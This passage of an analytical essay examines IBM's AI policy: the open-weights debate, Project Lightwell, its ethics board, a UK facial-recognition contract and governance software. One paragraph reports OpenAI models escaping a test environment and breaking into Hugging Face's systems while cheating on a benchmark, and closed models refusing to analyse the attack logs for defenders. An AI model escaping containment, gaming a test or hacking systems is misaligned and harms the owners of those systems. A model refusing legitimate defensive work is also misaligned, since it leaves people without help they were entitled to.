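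Thomas also argued that openness moves profits rather than destroying them. In his view, they shift from whoever owns the base layer to whoever is good at implementation, reliability, orchestration and trust, which is a fair description of what happened with Linux. Those strengths are also what IBM sells.

The history is more mixed than he suggested. Linux and much of the software that runs the internet are open, but banks have run their core systems for decades on IBM mainframes, whose main operating system, z/OS, is closed. Banks trust it because IBM tests it, supports it and takes responsibility for it under contract. Infrastructure needs someone accountable for it, and openness is one way to achieve that.

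Thomas wrote that the logic of open software "increasingly applies to the models themselves", which could mean anything from letting more outsiders test a model to letting everyone download it. He did not ask Anthropic to publish the weights of Mythos. If he meant only outside testing, few people would disagree with him.

### The case for holding weights back

The dispute intensified in July 2026, after a Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The letter opens with the success of open-source software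 since the 1980s (Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026)). IBM was among the first 25 signatories, of eventually more than 270. Google and OpenAI also signed, although both sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in a post for the company on 27 July. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He was concerned about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or biological attack. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, strengthen the safeguards or switch the model off. A developer that releases the weights can never withdraw the model, and will find it very hard to monitor its use or apply safeguards. Anyone with the skill can also retrain a downloaded copy until it stops refusing harmful requests.

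Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology an attacker could move quickly, while a defence might take years even if all went well. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but would exempt the less capable models that startups and universities tend to make.

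Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest here. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites critics, including Trump adviser David Sacks, who fear that scrutiny of open models would entrench the largest companies. But IBM has an interest too, because it installs other people's models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) found that a company's business model often predicts its position. The interests roughly cancel out, so it makes more sense to look at the arguments.

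Anthropic's position is awkward because a month earlier, when a US export-control order applied to its own models in June, it had objected that the capability in question was already widely available elsewhere. The Next Web pointed out that defenders of open weights make the same argument. But the episode also illustrates Amodei's point. The order led to a shutdown, which was possible only because Anthropic still controlled the weights.

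NVIDIA, the AI chipmaker, gathered IBM, Red Hat and more than a hundred other organisations into an Open Secure AI Alliance that same July. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA accepts that people can misuse open models and remove their guardrails, but replies that the risks "do not disappear in closed systems". An incident at Hugging Face that month gave this argument some support. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face then asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs, but they refused on security grounds. It instead ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

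The incident is good evidence that defenders need capable models they can run themselves, since a company under attack cannot wait for a vendor to approve its request. It also shows that closed models can do serious damage without being stolen. But GLM 5.2 was already public and was good enough for the job, so the incident doesn't show that a model as strong as Mythos should be published.

### Can outsiders repair a model?

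Thomas's analogy depends on a process that works well for source code. A programmer reads the code, finds the faulty line and sends a correction to the project's maintainers, who check it and publish a new version that everyone can install.

This sequence fails at almost every step for model weights. Weights are billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal faults the way reading code does. Outsiders can still learn a great deal by testing the model as often as they like without the developer's permission, studying its inner workings and using the same version for years, which lets other researchers repeat their experiments. Inspection is therefore a real benefit of open weights, though it depends more on experiments than on reading for errors.

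Repair is harder because the usual method, further training, may leave the fault in place or create a new one. When Tapestry's researchers trained a model further on material from particular cultures, its answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. If a careful team cannot reliably change something that visible, there is little reason to expect volunteers to patch a dangerous capability.

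Outsiders also lack much of the information they would need to find the cause of a fault. The AI Alliance acknowledged when it launched Tapestry that decisions about an open-weight model's training data, objectives, design and evaluation usually stay with the institution that made it. A downloaded model is closer to a compiled program than to source code, because people can run and modify it but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

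The biggest difference is who wants the fix. People who run a web server have good reason to install a fix because the flaw endangers them. A model's safeguards protect other people from the user, so a criminal would keep the old copy even if the developer published a perfect correction.

### How close the open models are

Restricting the strongest closed models achieves little if open ones can already do the same things. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that much of the ability attributed to Mythos came from the system around it, including computing power, specialised tools and some freedom to act. Smaller models in a well-designed system might do similar work more cheaply. If that is right, Glasswing's restrictions protect less than they seem to, and testing the model alone would understate what people could do with it.

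The gap is now probably a matter of months. Amodei wrote that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Krishna's 90% figure suggests a similar gap, but it is an average, and the missing 10% may determine whether an attack on a well-defended network succeeds even if it makes no difference to a customer-service system.

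Moonshot's next model shows that a developer can reduce a model's hacking ability before release, though the effect may be limited. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. The model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement, perhaps because a model that is very good at programming can work out much of what was removed. The weights became public on 4 November.

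Removing the material is still better than teaching a model to refuse, because a user can undo that training fairly easily, while restoring missing knowledge takes data and skill. That will stop only some people. Moonshot deserves credit for trying the method and for reporting an unfavorable result. The result also supports Amodei's case for testing, since without the test nobody would have known how much hacking ability remained.

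A lead of a few months means that restricting access can give defenders a head start, which was Anthropic's purpose with Glasswing, but cannot keep a capability out of circulation for good. In June 2026, Krishna wanted the government to be able to step in when a model looks too dangerous. His position fits this approach, because the government would have to step in before a model's weights were openly released. It fits less well with Thomas's view that openness is a "design requirement".

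### Project Lightwell

IBM's response to Mythos was Project Lightwell, a $5 billion programme with its subsidiary Red Hat to secure open-source software. Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of which it rated as high or critical severity. Flaws had become easy to find, but there were now too few people to check, report and repair them, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

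More than 20,000 engineers are to do that work under Lightwell, using AI tools. They report flaws to a project's independent maintainers, then write and test fixes. Large companies seldom run the newest version of a program, because an upgrade may break something else. Lightwell therefore adapts each fix to the older versions that clients use, a practice called backporting, and the consulting firm Deloitte has joined to help clients install the patches (IBM, 2026). IBM and Red Hat also send fixes back to the original projects, where anyone can use them.

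IBM and Red Hat funded Lightwell, and customers pay for it through subscriptions. Its early users are mostly large financial companies, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Visa. Millward reported in *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks* (2026) that Lightwell had made more than 7,500 patches available within weeks of its release, and that IBM told investors Lightwell opened up a market worth billions of dollars.

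Lightwell supports Thomas's argument fairly well for software. IBM can repair thousands of programs it does not own because their code is public, while only the vendor could do this for a closed program. Secrecy is also becoming a weaker defence because, as Hugging Face points out, AI is getting better at working out what closed software does.

But Mythos, a closed model under restricted access, found flaws that human readers had missed in code anyone could already read. IBM says Lightwell builds on what the company learned in Glasswing. Openness made the scrutiny possible, but carrying it out took a very capable model and a great deal of paid labour. Thomas did list active maintenance among his conditions, and the $5 billion gives some idea of what that costs.

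Matt Hicks, Red Hat's chief executive, has gone further than Thomas in saying what has to change. Open-source developers used to describe a flaw publicly and trust that many people would help fix it. AI can now turn such a description into an attack, so Hicks wants "smaller trusted circles" to handle the details until a patch is out. The secrecy is temporary, and he expects open source to become stronger. But the approach follows the same reasoning as Glasswing, and Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, is making it the default.

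A bank with a subscription also receives a tested fix for the old version it runs, while a small hospital running the same version without one may have to upgrade or write its own patch. Once the fix is public, attackers can study it to find the vulnerability.

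## Governance inside companies: the AI Ethics Board and watsonx.governance

IBM does not think that law alone can govern AI, so Montgomery also wanted companies to have an ethics official and an ethics board. In her Senate testimony, she wrote that a company unwilling to state its principles and build teams to live up to them "has no business in the marketplace". A bank, for example, makes many decisions about AI that legislators will never hear about, so it needs people inside the company who can make them well.

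She also thought companies had a commercial reason to do this, because they would otherwise lose customers. That is plausible for IBM, whose customers can switch to a competitor, but the people most at risk are usually not the customers. Someone refused a loan never chose the bank's software, and an asylum seeker cannot choose a different government to process their fingerprints.

### How the board works

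IBM gave its AI Ethics Board a mandate in 2019 and has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. Montgomery previously co-chaired it with Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Rossi now co-chairs it with Betsy Greytok, according to IBM. The board also covers newer technologies such as quantum computing.

In 2021 the board consisted of about 20 department leaders, according to a Reuters report in Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). In its account of the board's first five years, IBM (2024) quoted members responsible for sustainability, public policy, research and products, all IBM employees. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board.

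Most cases start with a "focal point", an employee in each business unit who looks out for ethical problems. According to Reed in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, the focal point handles low-risk cases independently. A riskier case gets a formal assessment and goes to the board, and some uses always need the board's approval. Reviewers consider what data the system uses, who will use it, whether it could violate anyone's rights and what the board decided in similar cases. They also ask whether someone could later use the system for an unintended harmful purpose.

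The board can attach conditions to a project or reject it. Its best-known refusal came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a client wanted facial recognition adapted to detect fevers and face coverings. Montgomery told Reuters that the board declined because manual checks would work and intrude less on privacy. Refusals may be unusual. *How to Avoid Ethical Red Flags in Your AI Projects* (Currier, 2025) quotes Rossi, who wrote that year that a review "may lead to modifications".

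Twenty executives cannot read every proposal in a company of IBM's size, so it makes sense to sort cases first. But this often leaves the most important judgement to the focal point, who works in the unit that wants the project to go ahead. If the focal point underestimates a risk, the board may never hear of the case.

The board makes the results of its reviews available to all employees, according to IBM (2023). This is a useful check, because many people can then notice a bad decision. Outsiders get white papers and general guidance instead, so they can't easily tell how often the board says no. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that a truly independent and transparent company committee might be better than any other solution, but he did not think it was realistic. Bill Foster, a US congressman, pointed out that a company asked to give up profits for the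 good of society will worry about its shareholders and competitors. He concluded that the law should bind all companies, which is roughly why IBM wants regulation as well as ethics boards.

### Facial recognition

Krishna wrote to Congress on 8 June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (as quoted in Notre Dame's *Why IBM decided to halt all facial recognition development*). He added that IBM "firmly opposes and will not condone uses of any technology", including other companies' facial recognition, "for mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights and freedoms", or for any purpose inconsistent with its principles. Montgomery later told senators that the AI Ethics Board had been central to the decision to withdraw the products.

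Three years later IBM agreed to build a system with facial recognition for the British government. The Home Office (2023), which runs immigration and policing policy, published the award on 21 July 2023. Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, reported that the contract was worth £54.7 million and that IBM would start with fingerprints, then add face matching, first for immigration and later for law enforcement. The contract runs until June 2028, according to BidStats' *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023).

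The platform compares one person's photograph with a database of photographs of many people, a method called one-to-many matching. In September 2020, IBM had described this as the type of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" or other human rights violations.

IBM denied breaking its word. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, told Wilding that the company still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition and that the platform "is not used in mass surveillance". He said the platform helps officers identify suspects from stored photographs and fingerprints, and cannot take in the video normally needed to pick faces out of a crowd. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no use of one-to-many matching is compatible with human rights law.

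IBM probably kept the first commitment as Krishna worded it, because a system built for one ministry is not a general-purpose product. But many readers in 2020 thought he had promised more. The University of Notre Dame, which runs a technology ethics lab with IBM, reported that the company had halted all facial recognition development.

The second commitment is harder to judge because racial profiling does not require video. Officers could search for people of one race more often, or the system could produce more false matches for them. Searching stored photographs is very different from scanning a crowd, and the lack of video does limit the system. But although Mufti said IBM does not support racial profiling, his technical explanation only dealt with surveillance.

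Wilding reports that Amazon barred police from using its face comparison feature in criminal investigations and Microsoft barred American police from using its Azure service. Both companies restricted a use, as IBM wants governments to do. Krishna's clearest commitment instead covered a type of product, so it did not rule out police work.

Six weeks before the contract began, Montgomery told the Senate that AI for law enforcement needs transparent tests for bias and continual monitoring. In his reply, as Wilding quotes it, Mufti doesn't mention bias tests, monitoring or a review by the ethics board. If the board approved the contract, its reasons would be worth publishing because they would explain how this system differs from the kind IBM had condemned.

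IBM had also signed an earlier deal. Two months after Krishna's letter, Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that IBM would supply a platform police could use to search for biometric matches. TechSpot later found that IBM's post containing the letter had disappeared from its website, apparently in early 2022. Bids for the larger contract were due that May, but companies often remove old posts, so the timing may be a coincidence.

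### What watsonx.governance does

With the Home Office, the dispute was over what IBM would build. Its governance software is for the next stage, when a client has to keep track of its own AI. A bank that wants a model to help screen loan applications would go through roughly these steps:

1. An employee enters the loan-screening system in an inventory, with its purpose, its owner and the models it uses.
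2. The owner answers a questionnaire. The software uses the answers to pick out likely risks from the Risk Atlas, a catalogue of more than 60 that grew out of the ethics board's work.
3. The bank's risk or compliance staff approve the use, reject it or send it back with conditions.
4. As developers build and test the system, the software gathers information about it in a factsheet, such as the model's version, training data and test results. Montgomery compared IBM's factsheets to nutrition labels.
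5. Once the system is running, the software measures its accuracy, fairness and drift, and sends an alert if a result crosses a threshold set by the bank.

The inventory is the least sophisticated part, but it may be the most useful. Reed notes that legal teams and review boards often cannot see how their company uses AI, and they cannot assess systems they do not know about.

AI agents need more checks because a correct final answer can hide a bad step. An agent working on a loan application might reach a sensible recommendation after sending the applicant's bank statements to the wrong person. IBM has therefore added a catalogue of agents and the tools they use, along with tests of individual steps, such as whether an agent called the right tool.

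All of this depends heavily on the bank, whose employees answer the questionnaire, choose the thresholds and decide who has to approve what. A careless bank can fill in every form and still run a bad lending system.

### An alert at an invented bank

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for loans. The bank approves 60 applicants in the first group and 42 in the second. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. The bank has set its threshold at 0.80, a common choice that comes from an American rule of thumb for hiring, so the software sends an alert.

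The bank knows that the second group gets loans much less often. This is probably not just luck, because if both groups had the same chance of approval, a gap this large would appear only about 1% of the time. With 50 applicants in each group and the same observed approval rates, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the probability of a gap this large arising by chance would rise to about 7%. Staff should therefore look at the number of applicants as well as the ratio.

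The ratio doesn't explain the gap. Suppose the bank approves 90% of applicants with strong credit records and 30% of those with weak ones, whichever group they belong to:

| | Strong record | Weak record | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Second group | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 42 of 100 |

The bank treats people with similar records alike, yet it gets the same alert. Its lending could still be unfair, because credit records may reflect past discrimination or predict repayment less well for the second group. The bank would want to know how many rejected applicants would have repaid, but this is hard to find out because it never lent them the money.

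A manager could easily stop the alert without finding its cause. Approving six more people from the second group would raise the ratio to 0.80, and rejecting eight more from the first group would raise it to 0.81 but help nobody. The software would accept either result, so someone at the bank with the authority to change or suspend the system has to find the cause and decide what to do. IBM can supply the measurement, and a regulator can step in later if it learns of the problem.

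The bank also has to know which group each applicant belongs to. American lenders generally aren't allowed to ask about race outside mortgage lending, so they often have to estimate it from names and addresses, which adds errors.

In 2020, Google's cloud ethics committee unanimously rejected a financial company's request for a similar credit-scoring system because a model trained on past lending might repeat past discrimination, according to the Reuters article carried by Euronews. The committee then ruled out all deals involving creditworthiness until Google could solve the problem. IBM instead allows such systems and monitors them closely. There is a decent case for this, since human loan officers can be biased too and banks may measure them less carefully. But the invented bank had already turned down 58 people in the second group by the time of this alert, and tests before launch might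 have prevented some of those rejections.

### IBM's record on its own models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) gave IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's three editions. The index is the best-known outside assessment of openness about AI models. It scores developers on 100 items, covering how they build a model, what they disclose about the model itself, and how they distribute it and track its use. The 13 companies averaged about 41, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM disclosed six items that no other company did.

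The index measures disclosure, and a company can earn points by disclosing that it has nothing to report. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, at least 11 of IBM's 95 points were for answering that it had no such data, had not done the activity or could not share the details. For example, IBM got the point for government contracts by explaining that it cannot name customers without their consent. That is reasonable under the index's rules, but in a case like the Home Office's, the public most needs to know who the customer is and how it uses the technology.

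IBM would have come first even without those points. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses are much more transparent, and that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in. IBM put in that effort, and it has less to lose by explaining how it made its Granite models because it gives them away.

IBM's most revealing disclosure is that a model must average at least 0.8 on AttaQ before release. AttaQ is a safety test from IBM Research with seven categories, including violence, discrimination and leaks of personal information. Granite 3.0 8B scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in every category. But because IBM uses the average, a model could score 0.87 in six categories and only 0.40 in the seventh and still pass. No category deals specifically with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These weaknesses may matter little for small models, but they would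 make the threshold a poor basis for deciding whether to release a frontier model. Outsiders can identify them only because IBM published the threshold.

The same disclosures help show whether IBM has kept its voluntary commitments. The White House pledge it signed in 2023 asked companies to have outsiders test models before release, protect unreleased weights and let people report flaws. IBM told Stanford that it pays two security companies, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack "select Granite models" before release. It restricts access to the weights until it publishes them, and it planned to pay up to $100,000 in total over a year to people who find ways around its safeguards. This is good evidence on weight security and the reporting of flaws, but only partial evidence on outside testing, because IBM does not test every model this way and the testers send their results to IBM.

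IBM also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. Signatories agreed to define the point at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached it. A minimum average score on AttaQ does not define that point or explain how IBM would respond.

None of this shows that fewer people come to harm, and there is little independent evidence either way. Reed lists four benefits that the consulting firm Gartner found when it studied IBM's framework: quicker handling of low-risk projects, a better-prepared board, larger-scale reviews and closer agreement on the company's aims. All four concern how smoothly the reviews run. A better study would compare, say, wrongly rejected loan applications at similar banks with and without the software. Until someone does that, the case for ethics boards and governance software rests mostly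 on the sensible idea that people are more likely to fix problems they know about.

### IBM's interest in the rules

IBM sells a product, watsonx.governance, that helps companies comply with the rules IBM recommends. Lindsey Sample, an IBM employee, connected the two in a post on the company's community site. She listed transparency, explainability, bias and risk management as themes of Montgomery's testimony and wrote that all of them "can be managed and addressed with watsonx.governance". She added that state and local governments should keep these points in mind as they write their AI policies.

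The ethics board also has close ties to the product. In 2024 its members included Ritika Gunnar, who ran product management for IBM's data and AI software, and the board's list of risks is now part of watsonx.governance. IBM describes its internal governance programme as a "living lab" for its products. This benefits customers, because IBM has to use what it sells. But because the board helps develop the software, it is in a poor position to tell the public if the software doesn't work.

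In IBM's favour, it published its policy in 2020, three years before it announced watsonx.governance. The timing is only a partial defence, because IBM had been selling OpenScale, an earlier tool for monitoring bias, since 2018. The better defence is that the policy doesn't require anyone to buy from IBM. A bank could keep its inventory in a spreadsheet or use a competitor's software. IBM also gives away the Risk Atlas and a toolkit for measuring bias, AI Fairness 360, which it donated to the Linux Foundation in 2020.

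The conflict of interest is more likely to affect what IBM leaves out of its proposals. They concentrate on documentation, testing and monitoring, all of which a company can buy, and give much less attention to outside inspection. The attestation Montgomery proposed for impact assessments is weaker than a duty to send the results to a regulator. Under her proposal, the invented bank could complete its assessment and sign the attestation without disclosing the 0.70 figure.
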